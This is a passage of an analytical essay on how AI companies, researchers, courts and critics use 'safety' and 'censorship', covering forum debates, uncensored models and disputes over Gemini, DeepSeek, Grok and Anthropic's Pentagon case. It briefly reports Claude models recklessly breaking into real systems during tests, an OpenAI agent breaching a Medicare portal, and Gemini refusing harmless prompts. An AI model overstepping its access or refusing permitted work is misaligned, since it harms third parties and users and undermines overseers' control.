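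On the other reading, companies talk about safety because they work on real dangers. The 2022 experiments partly support this. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers, and Bai and colleagues thought these models were becoming more willing to help with requests such as how to make anthrax. A company that trains a model to refuse that request can call the work safety without any hidden purpose. The comparison with aircraft may flatter the company, but it also implies inspection, and a company interested only in its own authority might prefer not to mention that.

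It is hard to tell from the documents which reading is right, because both predict much of the same language. A company will describe its experts and tests whether it does careful work or wants to look careful. For example, Google wrote that leaving decisions about some contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues see this as reinforcing Google's authority over everything else, since it presents such cases as exceptions. A more literal reader would see a company giving up some authority. If claiming power and conceding it both count as evidence of a claim to power, it is hard to imagine a document that could count against De and colleagues' interpretation.

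Some of the companies' wording still supports the sceptics. An instruction that lists "toxic", "illegal" and "dangerous" together applies whether or not anyone would be injured, and OpenAI's "license to operate" is a business interest. Other statements weaken the sceptics' case. Anthropic published the low agreement between its researchers and its workers, and explained how its data had taught models to be evasive. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet behave as the Spec describes. A company concerned only with looking authoritative would have had good reason to withhold these admissions, because critics can use them.

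Both readings can also be true at the same company, for different restrictions. A company has a strong case for calling a refusal "safety" when it can name the injury and explain how the answer would contribute to it, as with anthrax. The case is much weaker for the question about the most beautiful person, where the model avoided an opinion and nobody was in danger. Askell and colleagues asked those who deploy an AI to take responsibility for how they define alignment, and a company can partly do so by publishing its rules. Published rules would let the user see that the refusal was a mistake, but they would not by themselves give her anyone to appeal to.

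## Arguments among researchers and developers over what "safety" covers

Before AI companies talked about the "safety" of chatbots, a small research field used the word to mean preventing disasters. Its members have argued for years, largely in forum posts and essays, about whether the newer usage harms their cause. These texts are good evidence of the objections but poor evidence of how many people shared them.

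### From runaway machines to rude chatbots

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the start of the field's formal work to the 2000s and focuses on Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers of that period pictured an AI system as a rational agent that tries to get as much as possible of whatever it values, and asked what would happen if it acted in the real world. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. The danger comes from the machine's actions and would exist even if it never said anything offensive.

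David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern more respectable by including ordinary accidents, such as self-driving cars crashing. He cites the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. None of the five problems in that paper is about offensive language as such. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists them as harmful side effects, earning a reward without doing the intended task, supervising systems that are hard to check, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions.

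The broader term attracted researchers who did not work on extinction, so those who did began to say "existential safety". The meaning of "alignment" also changed. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it originally named the problem of making an AI that people could trust not to act against them. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, could translate "apple" into French if it was shown other fruit with their translations, but it did not follow plain instructions. Alignment techniques made it follow them, and researchers began to use "alignment" for getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger objects that a model can behave well without having the right goals, and that nobody can yet verify its goals. He thinks the loose uses of the word make the situation look better than it is.

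The same training also dealt with insults and stereotypes. Krueger recalls that racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models, and in 2022 Anthropic's workers rated toxic language and help with bank robberies on a single scale of harm. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, attributed some of the confusion to online platforms, which already had "trust and safety" teams that used the word for dealing with pornography and racism. When companies released image generators and chatbots to the public in 2022 and 2023, many people first encountered "AI safety" when their requests were blocked. Krueger quotes a researcher who recently told him "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

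### "Safety theater"

Image generators provoked the complaint before ChatGPT existed. On 23 September 2022 a user called Yitz posted *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*. LessWrong's *Censorship* page lists the post with 149 points and 42 comments. It also appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has strongly influenced the field.

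Yitz doubted that companies restricted their models to protect users, because blocking a harmful output delays the harm by a few months at most if the company publishes enough detail for others to copy the model. Yitz concluded that such a company mainly wants to avoid liability, since it would not release a model it believed was seriously dangerous. One commenter replied that faked photographs can hurt third parties, whom OpenAI might sincerely want to protect. Another thought companies were responding sensibly to newspapers that attacked them whenever a model produced something racist. Neither reply rules out self-protection, and OpenAI later named its "license to operate" among its aims.

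Yitz also argued that censorship tends to look wrong in hindsight, citing the Hays code, Hollywood's old rules on what films could show, and a Chinese image generator that rejected the word "democracy". A critic asked what was wrong with stopping a model from producing slurs, and mentioned a GPT-3 bot that people had manipulated into making violent threats. Yitz answered that software cannot measure violence directly, so it has to rely on rough signs. TikTok's filters, for example, had driven users to invent code words, which made videos about sex education and war harder to find. The critic accepted this for people's posts but thought wrongly blocking a language model's output did much less damage, and Yitz conceded that the argument was not particularly strong.

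Yitz argued that filtering the finished output hides failures without changing the model that produces them, so the public thinks the model is safer than it is and serious faults may go unnoticed. Yitz also feared that this could favour models that only appear to be aligned. Commenters replied that researchers working on extinction already assumed output filters would not stop a dangerous AI. Some thought that learning to keep a model from drawing pornography might teach developers something about controlling it in general, and one had heard this argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team. Yitz's worry is strongest where outsiders see only the filtered output, since a company can still examine what its own filter caught.

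The post's title claimed that calling content restrictions "AI safety" leads people to dismiss the work on extinction. As evidence, Yitz offered a few tweets picked more or less at random from searches for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Commenters pointed out that each had fewer than 1,000 likes and that Twitter's users do not represent the public, and one said he could find two opposing tweets for each one in the post. A defender compared the tweets to a barometer, which can help predict a storm even if you have no interest in how it works. But people trust barometers because they have checked them against many storms, and nobody had checked whether such tweets predict votes or funding.

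Another commenter asked who these lost supporters were, since they would have to dislike content filters, sympathise with work on extinction, matter to that work's success, and still confuse it with the filters. Later political events partly support Yitz. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have exploited the association between safety and "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He is unsure how well this has worked. Opponents of regulation might also have found another line of attack if the field had used a different word.

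Yitz advised companies to admit when a restriction protects them from lawsuits, and to use separate terms for reducing bias and preventing extinction. Where a restriction was unavoidable, Yitz preferred leaving material out of the training data to blocking a user's request, because a block feels more oppressive. One commenter described this as advice on how to censor people without their noticing, and wanted restrictions to be blatant so users could trust that there were no hidden ones. If hidden restrictions are harder to contest, as Ball and Hackemann argue, leaving material out of the training data might reduce accusations of censorship while making them more justified.

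### A name that nobody could dilute

Yudkowsky's answer was a deliberately awkward substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could plausibly apply to rude chatbots or unfair bank loans. Even MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, needed the old term beside the new one when it published a March 2023 post about a type of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" (MIRI, 2023).

*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "safe" to mean unlikely to cause mass death, a standard far removed from whether a chatbot offends anyone. It suggests that anyone who could deploy a powerful AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people would probably have solved most of the alignment problem. It adds that existing systems are already "safe" in the sense that they won't destroy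 the world, and that the difficulty is to make a system that is both safe and powerful enough to matter.

The new name did not spread widely. One forum commenter complained that the movement had given up the term "AI safety" without agreeing on a replacement, leaving critics to choose between being inaccurate and calling its members "doomers". Another warned against the phrase "kill literally everyone" because some people who fear an AI takeover expect survivors. A name that specific is hard to stretch to cover other concerns, but it includes a disputed prediction.

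In the replies to Yitz, someone proposed "security" instead. Another commenter objected that boat security keeps thieves away while boat safety keeps passengers from falling overboard, and that alignment seemed closer to boat safety. The reply was that, with advanced AI, the boat itself is thinking. Krueger says that some people have since rebranded their work as "AI security", which he attributes more to the political attacks on "safety" than to arguments like this one. There is no good evidence that a new name changed the research in any of these cases. MIRI's post used the old and new terms for the same kind of problem.

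### How the field formed

The forums where these arguments took place also helped create the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

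They illustrate how the community grows with an imagined computer science student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. People like this carry the community's idea of risk into companies, universities and policy organisations. The community also had help from the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which paid for many of its projects in 2022. The community survived when his exchange went bankrupt later that year.

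*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn of "monoculture", in which a close-knit group with its own jargon stops hearing objections. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In the replies to Yitz, members disagreed openly about evidence and tactics, but far fewer questioned whether extinction deserved the word "safety" more than other harms did.

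Ahmed has since gone further, saying in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists fund journalists' places in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She fears that readers will mistake a niche view for a consensus. But these facts do not show whether journalists were swayed by the funding or convinced by the arguments, and the warnings could be correct even if they are well funded.

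### The quarrel with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and lack of accountability. Many of them accuse the safety field of diverting money and attention from people AI is hurting now to disasters that may never happen. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They contrast it with a complaint from engineers that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model.

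In March 2024, the news article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported several people's views on what the term should cover. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and ensuring that banks use it to make fair loans, because these are different problems. He guessed that people working on bias were broadening the term to end work on preventing extinction. Mike Solana, an investor and critic of content moderation, called the confusion deliberate and said it benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity programmes. Neither offered evidence of such a plan.

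Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the opposite history. She said that academics and platforms' trust and safety teams had always understood safety broadly, and that the British government was now trying to narrow its meaning. Krueger's account does not fully support either side. If people worried about extinction chose the term "AI safety" partly for its breadth, they encouraged the broad use they later criticized as dilution. But Nelson's history combines two lines of work that had mostly developed independently. Albergotti reports that until recently, people studying bias and surveillance saw their fields as separate from AI safety.

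Albergotti also objected to the broad meaning on practical grounds. The American workplace safety agency does not also handle discrimination or carbon emissions, and he thought that people trying to prevent bioweapons should not also have to decide how ethnically diverse a chatbot's pictures should be. Someone who attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told him of a related worry, that grouping content moderation with bioweapons would make all of it look like "woke AI". This is the same concern about reputation that Yitz raised.

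Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet in practice treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. They say the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts politicians consult. Under the broad definition, every proposal would have to compete on its merits.

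This would not resolve Albergotti's worry, since outsiders may judge the whole field by whichever part annoys them most. It also shifts much of the dispute to the meaning of "harm", a word that social media companies had broadened under public pressure. Someone who thinks an offensive joke harms nobody will still say that a filter against it isn't safety research.

A vague word can also be useful. Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on an exact definition. Yudkowsky's precise terms would make such cooperation harder. But Wang warns that vagueness lets commercial and political interests present their aims as safety, and gives US restrictions on chip sales to China as an example.

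### Do different words keep people apart?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. After a language model discarded irrelevant papers, 6,442 remained. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

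They then labelled each author by the terms in that author's papers and counted who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Overall, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because each collaboration between the fields is counted once in the total, but once for each field when they are measured separately. All three percentages fit a split in which, out of 1,000 collaborations, about 469 would be between safety researchers, 362 between ethics researchers and 169 between the two fields. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of all collaborations would have stayed within one field.

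The division is probably less sharp than it looks from these numbers. Everyone who wrote a joint paper is credited with the same terms, so co-authors tend to receive the same label even if nothing separates the fields. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random, but this does not remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between co-authors and the words in their shared papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) had used terms from both lists.

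The study shows that vocabulary and collaboration are correlated. This could be because words influence whom researchers read and work with, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe, or because people who work together pick up each other's words. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that people in the two fields variously confront each other, ignore each other, work side by side on separate problems, or try to connect the fields. Trust and safety staff are another group. In Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, a former TikTok employee writes that trust and safety staff and AI safety researchers face similar problems but often discuss them separately, even though both call their subject safety.

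### "Uncensored" models

Some developers release models that they or others have modified to remove refusals, and usually call them "uncensored". In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to track how such models spread. His summary also calls them "safety-modified", thus describing them as both freed from censorship and altered in their safety.

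In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gives a developer's reasons for making them. He concedes that popular public chatbots should resist explaining how to build bombs or cook methamphetamine, and adds that alignment protects the company politically and legally. But he objects that American popular culture is not the only culture. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that "composable alignment" would let people choose the values they want.

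This argument about who has the right to choose works well for political and religious questions. It is much weaker for requests for bomb or methamphetamine instructions, because cultures don't need separate policies on those. The word "uncensored" covers both kinds of request, and a reader who accepts the argument about culture may extend it to a model that will answer anything.

Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* page uses "aligned" as praise. The company promises models "aligned to your values" and "without censorship", and tests them on RefusalBench, which measures whether a model helps with requests that other models commonly decline. Its announcement described Hermes 4 as "neutrally aligned". Hartford treats alignment as something a company imposes, whereas Nous uses the word to mean alignment with the user's values. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform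 ChatGPT* presented the release as part of a battle over who should control access to advanced AI.

For an earlier model, Nous went further and promised no "latent thoughtcrime", a phrase that compares moral refusals to the thought police in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability* explains that this model adapts to whatever world view the system prompt sets out. The user often doesn't write that prompt. If a business builds a product on such a model and writes the prompt, the model is aligned to the business, and its customers may have no more say than they would with ChatGPT.

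Users who dislike post-training also say that it has "lobotomised" a model, meaning that the model has lost ability. Giving the model the same tasks before and after training can test this claim, but it cannot settle whether the model is censored.

### When models act

The field's old concern about what machines do became much less hypothetical in 2026. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. People would not naturally describe preventing such break-ins as censorship.

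Such incidents might return "safety" to its earlier meaning, but that change seems to have started before them. By May 2026 Krueger was writing that people had gone back to using "AI safety" as shorthand for preventing extinction, although the term still covered other concerns. The LessWrong post *Language and my frustration continue in our RSI* suggests that people increasingly apply "loss of control" to systems already in use. This is only an impression, which its author asks readers to compare with their own. The author also worries that the phrase now sounds manageable, like a car skidding and then recovering. A better test would be to count how often texts about "AI safety" discuss actions and how often they discuss offensive or forbidden answers, before and after the summer of 2026. Roytburg and Miller's papers end in 2025, too early for this comparison.

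A language model's speech and actions are hard to separate. An agent breaks into a network by writing commands, so a developer who trains the model not to write them also restricts its answers to computer security students. Those students might call the refusal censorship.

The incidents also blur the line between AI safety and AI ethics. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age reported in November. The breach would count as a safety problem under either definition, since Yudkowsky's side could cite it as a machine acting outside its makers' control and Nelson's side as a present threat to people's privacy.

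## Public controversies in which the label was the issue

Arguments over what "safety" covers stayed mostly among specialists until newspapers and politicians began fighting over particular products. Four of these fights concerned Google's chatbot Gemini, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's limits on what the US military may do with Claude.

These controversies allow a rough test of the idea that people call a restriction censorship when they distrust whoever imposes it. If the idea is right, distrustful critics should use the word for many kinds of restriction, and people should choose milder words when someone they trust does something similar. Cases where critics intensely distrusted a company but still called its restriction something else would count against the idea.

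### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini. Within three weeks users were sharing its images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of America's founders as people of colour. Some users found that Gemini drew a Black couple on request but declined to draw a white one.

Critics on the right called Gemini's image tool "woke", and Musk called Google's programming racist. Google first admitted to "inaccuracies" in some historical pictures, but said that showing a wide range of people was generally good. On 22 February it stopped Gemini from drawing people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had overlooked requests for which a range made no sense. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused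 harmless prompts. A few days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some answers had "shown bias", and promised changes to product guidelines, testing and launch procedures. Within a week Google had moved from describing the problem as inaccuracy to describing it as bias, which was closer to what its critics were saying.

The two faults Raghavan described need different words. When the tool refused requests, it withheld something a user had asked for, which at least resembles censorship. The images of soldiers resulted from the tool adding something nobody had asked for, so "censorship" hardly fits them. "Woke" covered both faults because it describes the politics that critics saw behind the tool, without specifying what the tool did.

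Google let Gemini draw people again in late August 2024, at first only for paying users. Many conservatives distrusted Google, and it had blocked a whole class of lawful pictures for six months, but critics mostly took the block as an admission of error. Republicans in Congress later applied the word "censorship" to AI products in general. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google and 15 other companies, but not xAI, for any sign that the Biden administration had pushed them to censor lawful speech through AI.

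### DeepSeek R1 and "1776"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. People who asked it about the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square got a short reply saying the subject was beyond its scope. The public argument started from screenshots of such refusals, which researchers have since measured.

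Five days after the release, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2025) responded in *Seatbelts and straitjackets*. He found that, with web search turned on, the chatbot would begin to answer a question about China's human rights record and then break off. He called a guardrail a seatbelt when it keeps a recipe for mustard gas from users, and a straitjacket when it keeps history from them. He still wanted guardrails but asked whose values they should follow, and he proposed that companies disclose any that a government has demanded. He also feared that DeepSeek would make people suspect every public model, since outsiders had noticed its gaps only because they knew where to look.

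Ball and Hackemann report that China's regulator tests whether models give "safe" responses. A refusal that counts as safe in Beijing could therefore count as censorship in London. DeepSeek took little part in the argument and kept the refusals in its app.

DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could retrain it. On 18 February the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence, and described it as free of Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity's experts had listed about 300 subjects they knew the party censored. The company built a classifier to recognise those subjects, used it to pick out 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers to them. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 reasoned as well as the original.

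Perplexity used ordinary post-training, and a censor could use the same steps, as Ball and Hackemann warn. Perplexity called the new answers "unbiased". Few people outside China would dispute that description of the answers about Tiananmen Square, since the original model withheld well-documented events. The description is more open to dispute for answers about Taiwan's political status, where somebody at Perplexity had to decide what counted as unbiased.

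Meanwhile, Western governments were restricting DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app over privacy, and Australia and Texas banned it from government devices over security. These measures had a different purpose from the refusals, and the device bans left citizens free to use the app on their own devices. But the officials responsible described all of the measures as protective.

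### Grok and the search for truth

Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to competitors he considers woke. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Critics called this censorship. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the line.

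In May, Grok's replies about unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" that broke its own policies, and started publishing Grok's system prompts. Ball and Hackemann call it a purposeful realignment to promote Musk's political agenda. xAI did not publicly name who made the change, so outsiders have little way to tell which account is right. Ball and Hackemann's wider case does not depend on this episode. Musk had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked on subjects including left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and they report that the model's tone shifted quickly afterwards.

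In early July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, called itself "MechaHitler", and linked a Jewish-sounding surname with hatred of white people. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts dangerous. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction, and said it had acted to "ban hate speech" before Grok posts on X. The next day Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed a code change, which was live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

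In four days xAI went from using "hate speech", the platforms' term for a kind of content they forbid, to describing a technical fault. The first term would have required a company that advertises truth and free expression to say which claims it would suppress, while a fault in the code only needs to be repaired. The technical explanation may also be correct, since a model told to match the tone of extremist posts could well produce more of them.

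xAI avoided the word "censorship", but it entered the debate when other governments responded to Grok. On 9 July a Turkish court blocked Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan, and the Turkish internet-law scholar Yaman Akdeniz called this censorship. Poland's digital minister, who wanted the European Commission to investigate Grok, argued that free speech belongs to humans and not to AI. In January 2026, after Grok had let users make sexualised images of real people and the British government had threatened action against X, Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

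### Anthropic and "woke AI"

The fourth dispute began with a label, and a restriction followed later. By October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was attacking Anthropic over its politics. Fortune (2026) quotes his charge that the company had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations". He was objecting to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, not to anything Claude had written.

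Anthropic's chief executive replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and agreed with Vice President Vance about pursuing its benefits. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described the statement as a promise that the models were not politically biased. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* reports that Amodei also told an interviewer that the company's aims had never had anything to do with "woke" or opposition to it.

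In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration calls the Department of War, applied similar language to military purchasing. According to Air University, he announced that "responsible AI" would now mean "objectively truthful" systems used securely and lawfully, and that "equitable AI" was over. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reports that he also attacked "woke" AI while confirming plans to adopt Grok, despite the outcry over its sexualised images. A record of harmful output evidently did not disqualify a model. The administration had already ordered agencies not to buy "woke AI".

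### Who may limit an army's use of Claude

This account of the dispute that followed comes mainly from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, nor could it alter or switch off a deployed model. The dispute was therefore about a rule for the customer, unlike the other three, which concerned what a model produced.

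In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Amodei agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. He made an engineering judgement that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and a political argument that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not foresee. Anthropic called Claude unsafe for both uses, though the reasons were of different kinds.

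Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they mostly agreed about what the military should not do. They disagreed about whether a supplier had the right to forbid it, which is a question of legitimacy.

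Officials' language became harsher within days. At a private meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

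By 2 March the complaint had become about security. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo of a "black box" under the control of a "hostile party", with possible "hidden biases or backdoors". Two days later, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin found it hard to reconcile the memo with this message.

"Supply-chain risk" brings to mind spies and sabotage, and the law Hegseth cited uses the word "adversary". His supporters understood the term more broadly. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on access can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

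This label had large effects. Two federal agencies cut off Claude on the day of the posts, others followed within a week, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Of the four disputes, this is the clearest case of an institution changing its conduct along with its words. But agencies were obeying a presidential order, and contractors feared a legal ban. The effects show what an official designation can do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether "woke" alone would have lost Anthropic any customers.

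### Two courts read the same posts

Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* described the dispute as a feud over "AI guardrails", the term most favorable to Anthropic. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin wrote that "trust" was the only remaining reason that applied to Anthropic alone.

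Anthropic had also challenged a parallel designation under a second law, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not require an adversary. It lost that challenge in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided 2–1 on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample grounds to see a risk.

Katsas counted Claude's training, including the training meant to give it good values and a balanced character, among Anthropic's "restrictions". Developers who describe a model as harmless present its refusals as a trait. The majority saw the same training as evidence that Anthropic could build its own preferences into a product the military relied on. Katsas added that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers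 for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Both judges inferred the motive partly from timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's speech could not explain the break, because the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won military work in 2025. Katsas pointed instead to a new development, Anthropic's refusal of a term the department considered essential. Lin reasoned that the two limits could not explain the break either, because they had been in force for two years without causing distrust, and pointed to the public quarrel, which was new. The final refusal and the height of the quarrel came in the same week, so timing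 alone cannot show which one was the motive. Lin also argued that the refusal was a weaker explanation because the government said it would still have feared secret changes to the model if Anthropic had signed.

The judges also disagreed about how much the insults mattered. Lin treated "arrogance", "woke" and "virtue-signaling" as direct evidence that officials were punishing a viewpoint. Katsas thought that such rhetoric seldom helps a court judge whether an official acted lawfully, and found that the underlying issue was a demand for contractual access. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she found that the law did not authorise the measure, so she did not rule on the question of speech.

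The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering further review. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, suggested that a rehearing was likely. Anthropic had not given up its two limits in the negotiations, and neither ruling required it to change Claude.

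The case also provided evidence of how Anthropic describes a competitor's restrictions, which its policies could not provide. Lin's ruling describes a press report of an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". Yitz had used the same phrase against AI companies in 2022. Amodei seems to have been reserving the word "safety" for his own side, though he was complaining that the layer was too weak, and he might have been right.

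### A charge of excluding dissenters

Anthropic faced an accusation from the opposite direction in June 2026. In *Claude shows the future*, a column for the conservative Blaze Media, Kendal (2026) described denying AI tools to a lawful group with disfavoured views as "AI-era censorship" and compared it to the way social media companies had banned, demonetised or hidden conservatives. He argues that if AI will define the future economy, as the industry's leaders insist, a company that refuses people access on ideological grounds also restricts their part in that economy.

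Kendal's complaint is about access, so a banned Facebook account is a closer precedent than a refused pamphlet. Judging it would require knowing which rule Anthropic applied and whether it applied the same rule to comparable groups on the left. Amodei had earlier denied that his company has any stake in arguments over "woke", which addresses the general suspicion of bias but does not explain this exclusion.

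Under the state-only definition, a private company that turns away a customer is not censoring anyone, but a government that punishes a company for its public statements, which is what Lin found, comes much closer to censorship. Yet accounts of the Pentagon dispute seldom apply the word to officials. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* is an exception. It discusses a White House proposal of 20 March that would let Americans seek redress when agencies try to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". Under the heading "Preventing Government Censorship", the magazine called this ironic because the administration had just tried to compel outputs from Anthropic. That is slightly inaccurate, since the department had demanded freedom to use Claude, not particular answers.

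### Does distrust predict the word?

The four disputes and Kendal's column contain at least eight separate restrictions, and distrustful people called about half of them censorship.

| Restriction | Who distrusted whom | What they mostly called it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini declines to draw white people | Conservatives, Google | "Woke", racist |
| Google blocks all pictures of people | Conservatives, Google | An admission of error |
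| DeepSeek declines to discuss Tiananmen Square | Western writers, China's government | Censorship |
| Grok's instructions exclude sources critical of Musk and Trump | Critics of Musk, xAI | Censorship |
| xAI blocks hate speech in Grok's posts | Critics of Musk, xAI | A necessary correction |
| A Turkish court blocks Grok's posts | A Turkish legal scholar, the state | Censorship |
| Anthropic limits military use of Claude | The Trump administration, Anthropic | "Woke", a veto, a supply-chain risk |
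| A lawful group is denied access to Claude | A conservative columnist, Anthropic | Censorship |

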